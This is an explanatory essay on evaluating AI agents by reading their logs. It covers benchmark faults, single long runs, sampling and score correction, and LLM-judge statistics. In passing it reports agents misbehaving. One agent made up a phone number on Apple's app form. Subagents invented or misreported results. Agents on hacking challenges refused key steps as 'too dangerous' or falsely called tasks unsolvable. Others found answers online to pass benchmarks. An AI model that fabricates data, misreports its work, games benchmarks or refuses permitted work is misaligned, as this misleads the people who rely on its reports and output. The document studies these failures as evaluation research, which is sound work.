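Many of these problems are mistakes by benchmark designers, and the obvious remedy is to design better benchmarks. The airline tasks give this argument considerable support. Amazon's team reviewed every task directly and found 20 of the 25 faults that Kirgis and colleagues later reported. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), a newer test with emotional customers, reports that a manual review of all 580 tasks found 101 that needed correction before release. Reading logs is a convenient way to find faults such as a wrong date of birth in an answer key, but reviewing the tasks directly can also find them.

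Kirgis and colleagues reply that nobody can foresee every shortcut a capable agent will find. This is persuasive for long tasks with internet access, where a designer would have to anticipate everything the agent might look up or modify. Benchmarks also break after their release. Nine of the 28 tasks that Terminal-Bench repaired had become faulty because outside software or websites had changed. *Veritas* ran the official solutions to 66 tasks from a more recent version, Terminal-Bench 4.0, and 22 failed those tasks' own tests, though the set-up used to run them may have been the cause.

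Some direct evidence suggests that logs reveal faults that a review of the tasks misses. Mohl and colleagues cite a study of automated auditing on ScienceAgentBench, where adding full logs raised the share of known faults that the auditor found from 83.3% to 91.7%. That increase could be just one extra fault out of twelve, so the evidence is thin. A larger audit of 168 benchmarks, which included logs for only some of them, also found more major problems when it included logs.

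### Do only outcomes matter?

Another objection is that a success should count however the agent achieves it. An employer who wants a bug fixed may not care whether the agent worked out the solution or found it online, and finding it can take skill.

Kirgis and colleagues answer that a benchmark is meant to predict how an agent will perform elsewhere, so it matters whether the agent would still succeed in a different setting. One useful test is whether the same shortcut would be available in real work, and the log is often the only record of how the agent succeeded. Letting an agent search the web for a known fix may be realistic, because programmers can do that too. But they can't look up next month's version of the project, so an agent that passes by doing so gives no evidence that it can fix bugs nobody has fixed yet.

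The objection also fails when the grader checks only part of the outcome. An agent may charge the wrong card and then correct the mistake, or read private records it didn't need, and still leave the database exactly as the answer key requires. Both are outcomes that a customer would care about.

A more practical worry is that people can't read all the logs, so they have to rely on LLM judges, which make mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues argue that looking for a specific behaviour in a finished log is easier than carrying out the task. Mohl and colleagues' results only partly support this. Their automated scanners found real faults in five widely used benchmarks, including some that human reviewers would have struggled to find unaided. But the scanners missed others, and their performance varied a lot with the benchmark, the type of fault and the model used.

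## Single long runs: an agent that published an iPhone app and agents that attempted AI research

Customer-service conversations are short and cheap enough for researchers to run thousands of them. Other tasks take an agent days, so researchers can afford only a run or two and have to learn what they can from the logs. In 2026 the group that audited τ-Bench Airline reported two such experiments. In one, an agent published an iPhone app. In the other, agents worked on open questions in AI research and wrote papers that experts rejected.

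### Why researchers run some tasks only once

Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic spent about $20,000 having Claude agents write a C compiler, a program that turns code in the language C into instructions a computer can run. Repeating the project 300 times would cost about $6 million. Comparing agents with people is expensive too. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 tasks that last 32 hours would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time, which could easily cost more than a million dollars.

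For tasks like these, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, recommend what they call open-world evaluation. Researchers give an agent a long, messy, real-world task and study a small number of runs in detail. Five features mark such an evaluation, and no single one is decisive:

- Openness: the agent deals with real users, services or platforms instead of a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment).
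- Complexity and duration: the task would take a person days or weeks and has many steps that depend on each other.
- Number of tasks: there is one task, or a few.
- Human intervention: people may help when the agent meets an obstacle that has nothing to do with the ability under test.
- Method of evaluation: the conclusions come mainly from reading logs and not from an average score.

Carlini's compiler counts as an open-world evaluation even though the agents worked in a sandbox, because it fits the rest of the pattern.

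Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmarks can overstate or understate what an agent can do. Any task specified precisely enough to grade automatically is also precise enough for developers to train on, which can inflate scores. An agent may also fail a benchmark task because a website asks it to prove that it is human. In a single long run, a person can complete that check and let the agent continue. Open-world evaluation can therefore show what an agent can do at its best, but it is a poor measure of typical performance.

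### An app for breathing exercises

The first experiment tested whether an agent could get a simple app into Apple's App Store. Besides writing the code, which was the easy part, the agent had to sign the app, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and pass a review by Apple's staff. Kapoor and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 in a general-purpose scaffold called OpenClaw, and gave the agent a virtual Mac and the accounts it needed. They told it that this was an evaluation and that unnecessary requests for help would count against it.

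The agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, put a privacy policy online, complete the forms and submit everything. Apple approved the app ten days later.

The run cost about $1,000, which is more than the task requires. Development and submission cost $25, and nearly all the rest was spent checking whether Apple had finished its review. The researchers had set the agent to check every five minutes, which makes 2,880 checks in ten days, at about 34 cents each. OpenClaw's normal interval of 30 minutes would have meant 480 checks. According to the log, the agent also cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3 partway through by passing the checks to subagents (helper agents with less text to process) and keeping shorter notes.

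People stepped in five times. Four of these were due to Apple's rules, such as a security dialog that software may not click, or to a crash of the scaffold. The fifth was avoidable, because the agent couldn't find login details it already had. A team member suggested reusing them, and the agent then found a stored access key and continued without logging in. Kapoor and colleagues call this a memory management problem rather than a capability gap. That seems a little generous, since keeping track of things over ten days is a large part of what makes a long task hard.

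### The invented phone number

One of Apple's forms asked for a phone number. The agent had none, and instead of asking for one, it made up a plausible number from a range reserved for fiction. Apple approved the app anyway. The researchers checked on the agent every day but noticed the fake number only when they reviewed the logs later.

A grader that only checked whether the app was in the store would have recorded a success. The run shows that an agent can get an app past Apple's review, but not that it can complete the forms truthfully without more help. Kapoor and colleagues suspect that their instruction penalising requests for help encouraged the agent to make up information. They can't confirm this from the log and would need to repeat the run without that instruction to find out.

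Apple's approval was a lenient test in other ways too. The app has a sound switch that does nothing, and its App Store picture has formatting errors. Apple's reviewers raised no objections, so the experiment didn't test how the agent would respond to one.

### What one published app can establish

The run supports a fairly strong existence claim because the group reports every attempt. It made two dry runs, which stopped before submission, and one full run. The app would be much weaker evidence if it were the best of 50 attempts, for the reasons given earlier about picked successes.

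A single run is little evidence of reliability. One success in one attempt is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate as low as 5%. But even a rate that low would give Apple reason for concern. At $25 an attempt, each published app would cost $500 on average, plus whatever the agent spent on monitoring. A spammer might accept that, but a business with one app to publish would not accept failing 19 times out of 20. Kapoor and colleagues told Apple about the result four weeks before they made it public.

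Single runs are also unreliable for ranking models. Suppose one model succeeds 60% of the time and another 40%. If each gets one run, there is a 36% chance (0.6 × 0.6) that only the better model succeeds, a 16% chance that only the worse one does, and a 48% chance that both get the same result.

Kapoor and colleagues list these limits and several others. Nobody can repeat the run exactly, because Apple's reviewers and the internet keep changing, and an agent with internet access may find a ready-made solution instead of working one out. Human help makes it harder to tell what the agent did and what people did. Blaming the scaffold for the crash, for instance, was a judgement call. Experts have to assess the results, which takes time. Logs can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, so there may be other invented details that nobody has found. The group published the app agent's logs so that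 others could look.

### Questions from two unpublished papers

In the second experiment, the group tested whether agents could do AI research when there is no score to improve. Some developers had tested this by submitting AI-written papers to conferences, but acceptance is a noisy measure. When the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the ones that are accepted.

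Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used a method that they call shadow evaluation:

1. The authors of an unpublished paper write down one of its main research questions, without hinting at promising approaches.
2. An agent works on the question and writes its own paper.
3. The original authors grade the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

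Because the original paper isn't online, the agent can't look up the answer.

They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The first, on "personas", was about whether one can split a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). The second was about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The task was to design an alarm that goes off when changes in the data make the model less accurate, but not when the changes are harmless.

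For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 ran in OpenClaw for up to six days, with $3,000 to spend on calls to the model, separate credit for computing and full access to the web. It could also send drafts to several AI reviewers. The original authors gave the two papers these grades:

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
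| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, "Reject" | 1, "Strong Reject" |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

The TabPFN agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal could. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap". He also wrote that in his experience those signals don't work, so the agent's results may have been right even though its conclusion didn't follow from them. The agent's own alarm did well on artificially altered data, scoring 0.76 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but it scored only 0.60 on data that had changed naturally.

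David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, objected that the agent had apparently hand-picked its five traits and that its results didn't extend to ten. He also thought its main measure might be circular, because the agent had trained a model on text typical of a trait and then counted words typical of that trait in the model's output.

The agents did much better at the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, with almost no technical help. They didn't get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve, although most of the twelve colleagues the group surveyed before the experiment had expected an agent to do so. Both reviewers also thought the agents' first ideas resembled their own early approaches.

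### Five ways the runs went wrong

A grade of 1 or 2 out of 6 doesn't explain why agents with reasonable ideas and working code produced such poor papers. The group spent over a hundred hours on the logs, according to Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. Kirgis and colleagues describe five failures:

- Poor judgement about what makes a publishable paper. The agents tested their ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked data and treated the weak results as findings.
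- Uncreative responses to criticism. The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.
- Failure to start again. The TabPFN agent ruled out six approaches in its first 14 hours and then never changed direction, although it had 110 hours left.
- Poor use of resources. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.
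- Drifting away from instructions. Both papers broke the nine-page limit, which would have led NeurIPS to reject them without review. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five.

The logs are good evidence for most of this because they record times, spending and the order of events. The interpretation is less certain, and the researchers who ran the study disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or got locked into their first conclusions. The task may also have contributed, since agents had to write a paper and couldn't report that they had no answer. An agent whose ideas had all failed therefore had to write up the failures.

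Kirgis and colleagues also found no sign in the logs that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make their papers look better. The agents had started with attractive claims and dropped them when the evidence contradicted them. Subagents misreported or made up results five times, but the main agent caught every case before the final draft.

### A different agent with the same question

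The scaffold, OpenClaw, could have caused the failures. A bug in it forced 14 restarts in the TabPFN run and five in the personas run, and each restart erased part of the agent's context. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, because the run with more restarts failed in the same ways as the other. But both runs had restarts, so comparing them can't show what would have happened without any.

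Their better evidence is a third run, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol worked on the TabPFN question in Codex, the company's own scaffold. This run also made no new contribution, and its experiments were again too small, but the agent found and used a real dataset, whereas the Claude agent had relied mostly on artificial ones. It recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result instead of inventing a positive one.

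GPT-5.6 Sol mishandled its budget in the opposite way, using up its $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. Kirgis and colleagues count this as the same failure, poor awareness of resources. Because that category covers both spending too little and spending too much, it is easy to reproduce, so the repeat confirms the list of five failures less firmly than it seems to. The repeat does make it less likely that OpenClaw alone caused the poor research.

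Three failures in a row are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a success rate as high as 63%. How badly the agents failed and the similar mistakes in the logs are therefore much stronger evidence against them than the number of failures.

### Reviewers with a paper of their own

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers they were judging, and the papers were rival answers to their own research questions. This could have affected their grades. Africa, for example, wrote that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", which an outside reviewer wouldn't have held against it. He made the remark in a side comment and said he wouldn't put it in a real review.

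Both reviewers were also co-authors of the study, and its core team is known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. Kirgis and colleagues disclose both facts and acknowledge that they may have noticed the failures they expected more readily than other failures. They tried to limit the influence of their views by doing dry runs, setting generous budgets and involving colleagues who held different opinions.

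I doubt that bias explains the rejections. Whether a paper meets the page limit is a matter of fact, and the agents' AI reviewer, which had no rival paper to defend, made many of the same criticisms. But its agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because it was never given a good paper and might have rejected one too. Another AI reviewer recommended accepting some early drafts.

A bigger gap is that the study had no human comparison. The original papers took months, and the agents had six days. Some good researchers might also have produced a rejected paper in that time. The study shows that these agents fell well short of a conference paper, but not how they compare with a person under the same limits.

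### Better results on larger sets of tasks

By the autumn of 2026, tests on larger sets of tasks seemed to show something different. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's original plot showed the time horizon doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The updated plot adds much longer tasks and shows that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

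*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested something closer to research, using eight problems in AI development, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model. The model under test only designs experiments and interprets the results. A separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code, so coding skill doesn't affect the comparison. Each attempt has 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each problem, and the best human attempt set the standard.

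The main measure is

compute multiplier = (computing time the expert needed to reach a score) / (computing time the model needed to reach the same score)

If an expert took 40 hours to reach their final score and the model matched it in 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The estimate is rough because there were only eight problems, and the 95% interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. Opus 5.5 refused one problem, but excluding it for everyone hardly changed the result.

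A multiplier of 2.3 doesn't mean that the results were 2.3 times as good. Among leading models, the multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of these models' final results, measured against the experts', had doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. On this evidence, the speed at which models reach a good result has improved faster than the quality of their final results.

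A test of research ideas, *IdeaTaste* (2026), was less favourable. Six language models wrote more than 90,000 research proposals in four areas, using only the literature available in 2025. The benchmark then scored the proposals by how closely they matched what researchers in those areas published in 2026. The models matched the researchers in broad direction but fell far behind in concrete approaches. (It is a harsh test, since a good idea that nobody published gets no credit.)

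### How all of this can be true

Much of the difference probably comes from whether the agent can check its progress. In TasteVal, every experiment that yields a submission also returns a validation score, and Jaffe and Sherburn say they chose problems that are easy to verify and give quick feedback. An agent that tries a bad idea sees the score fall and can try something else. The TabPFN agent had no similar score from which it could learn that six failed signals were too few to support a general conclusion.

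METR's own update contains the same contrast. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* likewise finds that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can easily check answers, and warns that it may not extend to other work.

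The length of a task also matters. Suppose models complete half of the tasks that take a person 32 hours. A research question that takes a person 500 hours is about 16 times as long, which is four doublings. If the length of task that models can complete half the time doubles every four months, they would need about 16 more months to reach 500 hours, even if the answers were checkable. Models can therefore do well on METR's tasks and still fail at work that takes people months.

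A long project, like a long list of Tower of Hanoi moves, also offers more chances to make a mistake that spoils the result. On a test by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), agents started from a research idea and had to write the code, run it and report the results. Ai2's *AstaBench update spring 2026* (2026) reports that the best agent often completed 60% to 70% of the steps but only 3% of the tasks perfectly. An agent that gets each of ten independent steps right 70% of the time will get all ten right 2.8% of the time. A bad choice of data can ruin a whole paper, whereas a bad experiment in TasteVal only wastes some computing time.

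Kirgis and colleagues also tested different models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, while the multiplier of 2.3 is for the newer Opus 5.5. If the multiplier doubles every three months, a value of 2.3 implies that leading models matched the experts only about three and a half months before Opus 5.5. So Opus 4.8 may have been no better than the experts even on TasteVal's kind of problem. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in advanced AI research.

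Finally, TasteVal's human standard was less demanding than the shadow evaluations' standard, so an agent could meet the first and still fall well short of the other. TasteVal's was the best of a few experts with 40 hours of computing, while the shadow evaluations required a paper good enough for a top AI conference.

### What remains unexplained

The agents in the shadow evaluations got plenty of criticism from AI reviewers and still didn't deal with the central objections, so lack of feedback can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps written criticism is harder to act on than a falling score. Or perhaps the agents are good at improving a known kind of solution but poor at finding a new kind. The study doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

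It is also unclear which part of research judgement is weak. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models design better studies than the published work of a leading political scientist but mostly fail to pick better questions. In the shadow evaluations, experts gave the agents their questions, and the agents failed at the design. The models and fields differed, and either could explain the conflicting results. The *IdeaTaste* result fits the shadow evaluations better, since there too the first ideas were sensible and the problems arose in the concrete approach.

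A newer model such as Opus 5.5 could attempt the same kind of open-ended question, alongside researchers who had never worked on it and had the same six days. Blind reviewers could grade all the papers together. That would show how much of the gap comes from the model, the time limit and the reviewers. The test would need new questions, because the personas paper is now public and an agent with web access could read it.

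## Combining trace reading with a score: sampling, labelling and correction

A benchmark with a thousand short runs calls for a different approach from a single six-day project. Nobody will read every log, but an evaluator can read a random sample and use it to correct the score. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* sets out four general principles for this kind of work, and Dubois and colleagues go through it step by step. Together, with a little ordinary survey practice added, they suggest a procedure like this:

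1. State the claim, including whether it is an existence, frequency or inability claim.
2. Check that the logs contain what the claim depends on. A reader can't tell whether an agent cheated without seeing all the instructions it had.
3. Draw runs at random, separately from the passes and from the failures.
4. Read some of them without a checklist, and note whatever seems to explain the result.
5. Turn the notes into a rubric, with a definition of each category and examples that do and don't fit it.
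6. Have two people label the same runs independently, without knowing what result the evaluator expects.
7. Test any LLM judge against human labels, on runs that nobody used to write the rubric.
8. Compare how common each label is among passes and among failures. If an agent often tried to cheat but nearly always failed anyway, cheating hasn't raised its score by much.

Dubois and colleagues also recommend looking at odd runs, such as successes with suspiciously few steps or runs that hit the token limit. These runs are useful for finding faults, but not for measuring how common a fault is.

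Their own example began with unexpectedly low scores on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges. When they read some of the low-scoring runs, they found agents that declined key steps as "too dangerous" or gave up halfway. A search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" missed refusals that used other words, so they gave an LLM judge a rubric with four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. The judge's labels matched the human labels 99.0% of the time.

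Two weaknesses in the validation make that figure less reassuring. While reviewing the results, Dubois and colleagues noticed agents that abandoned a task and claimed it was unsolvable. They widened the definition of a refusal to include this and compared the judge with the same validation set again, so they never tested the new rubric on fresh runs. Also, only one researcher had supplied the labels, on the grounds that refusal is fairly objective. But an agent that calls a task impossible may be wrong about the task, and a second person might not have counted that as a refusal.

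### Agreement between two people

Suppose two people read the same 100 runs and look for shortcuts. Each of them finds 15, and they have 10 in common. They agree on 90 runs, but they would agree on most runs even if they labelled at random, because both usually answer "no". Cohen's kappa allows for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The chance that both say "yes" is 0.15 × 0.15, and the chance that both say "no" is 0.85 × 0.85, which makes a chance agreement of 0.745. So κ = (0.90 − 0.745) / 0.255, or about 0.61. The same 90% can mean very different things:

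| Labels on 100 runs | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Each person marks 50, with 45 in common | 90% | 0.80 |
| Each person marks 15, with 10 in common | 90% | 0.61 |
| Each person marks 5, with none in common | 90% | −0.05 |

In the last case, the two people don't agree on any example of the behaviour. A low kappa often means the rubric is unclear, and the remedy is to review the disagreements, revise the rubric and label some new runs. A high kappa doesn't prove the labels are right, since two people can share a misunderstanding.

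### Rare events and rates

An LLM judge that looks for one kind of behaviour can miss cases or raise false alarms. Precision is the share of flagged runs that contain the behaviour. Recall is the share that the judge flags out of all runs containing the behaviour.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 runs include a dangerous act, such as deleting a customer's database. Judge A flags 50 runs, including 18 of the 20 dangerous ones, so its precision is 36% (18/50) and its recall is 90% (18/20). Judge B flags 20 runs and is right about 15 of them, so its precision and recall are both 75%.

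Judge A is better for finding dangerous acts, because someone can read the 50 logs it flagged and discard the 32 false alarms, but nobody will look at the five dangerous runs that Judge B missed. For this reason, *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* recommends minimising missed cases when the aim is to find rare incidents. The F1 score, a common summary that takes the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is misleading here because it ranks B (0.75) above A (0.51).

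Judge B is better for estimating how often the act happens because it is calibrated, meaning that its reported rate is close to the true one. Its five misses and five false alarms cancel out, so it reports the correct rate of 2%, while Judge A reports 5%. But B's calibration depends on how common the act is. If 200 of the 1,000 runs contained it, a judge with the same error rates would flag only about 154.

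Recall is also hard to measure for rare acts, because someone has to find the cases that the judge missed. Judge A left 950 runs unflagged, and two of them contain a dangerous act. An evaluator who reads 100 of these at random has an 80% chance of finding neither, and recall will then look perfect. At 95% confidence, finding none in 100 is compatible with up to about 28 missed cases among the 950, which would put recall as low as 39%. Dubois and colleagues suggest starting with a broader search. To catch agents that looked up the answers, for example, an evaluator could flag every run that used the internet and then read those runs.

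### Correcting a score by hand

Suppose a grader passes 600 of a model's 1,000 runs, for a score of 60%. An evaluator reads 60 of the passes and 40 of the failures, chosen at random. Six of the 60 passes turn out to be false, perhaps because the agent found the answers online, and eight of the 40 failures are false because of faulty tasks. So about 90% of the passes are genuine, and about 20% of the failures should have been passes:

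corrected score = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.54 + 0.08 = 62%

The evaluator read only 100 runs, so this has a 95% margin of

1.96 × √(0.6² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 60 + 0.4² × 0.2 × 0.8 / 40) ≈ 0.067

or about 7 points either way. The original 60% is well within the margin, so the reading doesn't show that the model is any better than its score.

The headline score barely changes, even though the grader got about 14% of the runs wrong (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.2), because the two kinds of error largely cancel. Reading only failures, as in the τ-Bench Airline audit, would have raised the score to 68%, and reading only passes would have lowered it to 54%. The errors also matter to anyone who relies on individual results, because one pass in ten is no evidence that the model can do the task in the intended way. They may not cancel for another model. A model with the same 60% score and the same share of false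 failures, but which never looked up answers, would really have succeeded 68% of the time.

Using the grader's marks still saves a lot of reading. If the evaluator had ignored them and read 100 runs at random, the margin would have been nearly 10 points, and the evaluator would have had to read about 200 runs to reduce it to 7.

This margin accounts only for chance in which runs the evaluator read, not for mistakes in reading them or the choice of tasks. When a faulty answer key causes a false failure, fixing the key and regrading every attempt at that task is better than estimating how many other attempts it affected.

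### When an LLM judge reads everything

An LLM judge could label all 1,000 runs, which would remove the sampling margin but introduce the judge's own bias. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the result. If θ is the true success rate, q₁ the judge's chance of accepting a real success and q₀ its chance of rejecting a real failure, the judge will on average report a rate of

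p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

In their example, the judge wrongly rejects 10% of successes and wrongly accepts 30% of failures. A model that succeeds 20% of the time would score 42%, and one that succeeds 90% of the time would score 84%, so the 70-point difference between them shrinks to 42 points. The errors cancel out at a true success rate of 75%, with scores too high below that rate and too low above it. If the judge is more lenient with one model than with another, it can even rank them in the wrong order, much as one judge reversed the trend in OLMo-3's revisions.

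People can correct the judge's error by labelling some of the same runs. Suppose a similar judge accepts 670 of the 1,000 runs, or 67%. People then label a random sample of 200 and accept 122 (61%), while the judge accepts 132 of the same 200 (66%). The judge's rate is about 5 points too high, so the corrected rate is 67 − 5 = 62%. This is the simplest form of prediction-powered inference, a method that Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced.

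Lee and colleagues prefer to solve their formula for θ:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Suppose that, in the labelled runs, the judge accepted 110 of the 122 real successes and rejected 56 of the 78 real failures. Then q₁ is about 0.90 and q₀ about 0.72, and the corrected rate is 0.39/0.62, or 63%. The estimates are close, but their margins differ:

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
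| Human labels on 200 runs, no judge | 61% | 6.8 |
| Judge's rate minus its average error | 62% | 5.7 |
| Judge's rate corrected with q₀ and q₁ | 63% | 8.1 |

With a judge this poor, the formula with q₀ and q₁ does worse than ignoring the judge. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference always has the smaller variance of the two corrections. Lee and colleagues defend their choice by arguing that it still works when the labelled runs contain a different mix of successes and failures from the rest. This would be useful if the human labels came from an older set of runs and the judge's error rates had stayed the same. If the labelled runs are a random sample of the runs being evaluated, subtracting the average error is better.

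Even that saves little work here. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) measures the benefit by the "effective sample size", the number of human labels that would give the same margin without a judge. In this example it is about 280, so having the judge label all 1,000 runs was worth about 80 extra human labels.

A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge's labels a weight between 0 and 1, depending on how much they help. With enough data, a bad judge then can't make the estimate worse than it would be with human labels alone. But these methods can do badly with very few human labels, so *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) sets a minimum of 15. That is very low for estimating a rate, since 15 labels would leave a margin of about 21 points with the judge in this example.

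### Labelling 190,000 traces

Some researchers have LLMs label far more traces than people could read, to find out which reasoning habits are associated with success. Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, listed 28 "cognitive elements" from psychology, such as checking a step, working backwards from the goal and breaking a problem into parts. GPT-4.1 scored each element as absent (0), partly present (1) or present (2) in 192,212 traces. About 170,000 of these were text traces from 16 models that all tried the same 10,597 problems. The researchers also recorded 1,346 attempts by people thinking aloud on 30 other problems, and collected traces from 15 of the models on the same 30 problems.

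The 16 models used the elements in nearly the same order of frequency, although their accuracy ranged from 36% to 84%. Correct and incorrect traces differed more clearly. On the 30 shared problems, the average score for checking steps was 0.79 in the models' correct traces and 0.21 in their incorrect ones.

Logical coherence was weak evidence of a right answer in the models' traces, much weaker than in people's attempts. It averaged 1.81 in people's correct attempts and 1.02 in their incorrect ones, but 1.94 and 1.77 in the models' traces. Even the small gap for models may come from how Li and colleagues adjusted for length. Because longer traces contain more elements, the researchers lowered the scores of traces longer than 368 words and raised those of shorter ones. A fully coherent trace then scores 1.94 if it is 440 words long and 1.77 if it is 800. If the incorrect traces were that much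 longer, they could have been just as coherent as the correct ones.

On average, the link between the elements and success was 2.4 times as strong on open-ended problems, such as moral dilemmas, as on well-defined ones. That would make the labels most useful where there is no answer key. But GPT-4.1 both assigned the labels and judged whether the answers were right, so a bias towards thorough-looking text could create a link between the two. The risk is greatest on open-ended problems, where GPT-4.1 had only an answer by Claude Sonnet 4.5 to compare against. Li and colleagues measure how strongly each label is associated with success, but this doesn't show that labels improve on a prediction based on the model's score and the problem's difficulty.

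### Equal scores, different habits

In *Your Thoughts Tell Who You Are*, Chen, Mao and colleagues (2025) drew their categories from the traces instead of from psychology. They had Llama 3.3, an open language model, compare two models' traces on the same question and describe the differences. Llama then labelled other traces with these descriptions, and a simple classifier used the labels to predict which model had written each trace. When a prediction was wrong, Llama looked for further differences.

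The researchers applied this to 24,444 traces from 12 open models. For pairs of models that differed a lot in size, origin or specialism, the guesses were right 80% to 100% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The guesses were less accurate for closely related models.

The labels can reveal differences between models with similar scores. Qwen3-14B and QwQ-32B both got about 98% on a test of predicting what a piece of code will output, but Qwen3-14B spent more steps running through examples, while QwQ-32B spent more on analysing the inputs. This difference might help predict which model would cope better with unfamiliar code, but nobody tested that. The method selects labels that identify which model wrote a trace, and these may be unrelated to success.

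Chen and colleagues calculated odds ratios to connect the labels with success. Suppose 60 of 100 traces with a given label are right, and 30 of 100 without it. The odds of success are 60/40 = 1.5 with the label and 30/70 = 0.43 without it, so the odds ratio is 3.5. (The risk ratio, 60% divided by 30%, is 2.) For Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model they tested, traces in which the model checked whether a method applied to the question were more likely to be right, and traces in which it kept re-evaluating the same information were more likely to be wrong.

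### Why a correlation is not an effect

Neither ratio measures how a habit affects the answer, so a useless habit can look good. A harmless habit can also look bad if models do it mostly on hard problems, as the comparisons of traces with and without "wait" showed.

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at one problem. It gets the right answer in 60, gets a wrong answer in 20, and runs out of tokens in the other 20. It checks its answer in half of the right attempts and half of the wrong ones, and the check never changes anything. Of the 40 attempts with a check, 30 are right (75%). Of the 60 without one, 30 are right (50%), because this group includes all the unfinished attempts. The risk ratio for checking is therefore 1.5, even though checking has no effect. Comparing only attempts at the same problem doesn't correct this, since all 100 attempts are already at the same problem.

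The direction of a correlation can also depend on the problems. In the large collection by Li and colleagues, revising earlier steps correlated with failure on problems with a fixed procedure. But on the 30 shared problems, the models' correct traces contained more such revision than the incorrect ones (0.34 against 0.13).

Both teams therefore tried to change the models' habits. Li and colleagues turned the typical pattern of successful traces into instructions and tested them on 15 models, with 50 problems of each of 11 types. The five strongest models gained 9.7 points on open-ended problems. The five weakest lost 3.6 points overall, and the average change across all models and problems was 0.9 points. The strong models' gain is hard to interpret because the study didn't compare these instructions with others of similar length. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote both the instructions and the reference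 answers for open-ended problems, so the instructions may have made the models' answers more like the reference without making them better.

Chen and colleagues used a better control. They had four small Qwen3 models summarise their own traces on GPQA, add or remove steps according to the odds ratios, expand the summary into a full trace and then answer. Since rewriting a trace could itself change the answer, they also had the models expand unedited summaries. All four models gave more correct answers with the edited summaries than with the unedited ones. Three also beat their original accuracy, by 3.3% to 5.7%, but rewriting lowered Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy so much that it stayed below its original level even with the edits.

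This is good evidence that the edits helped, and much better than the odds ratios. But the models changed several habits at once and may have added correct facts along with the new steps, so any one habit could have contributed nothing.
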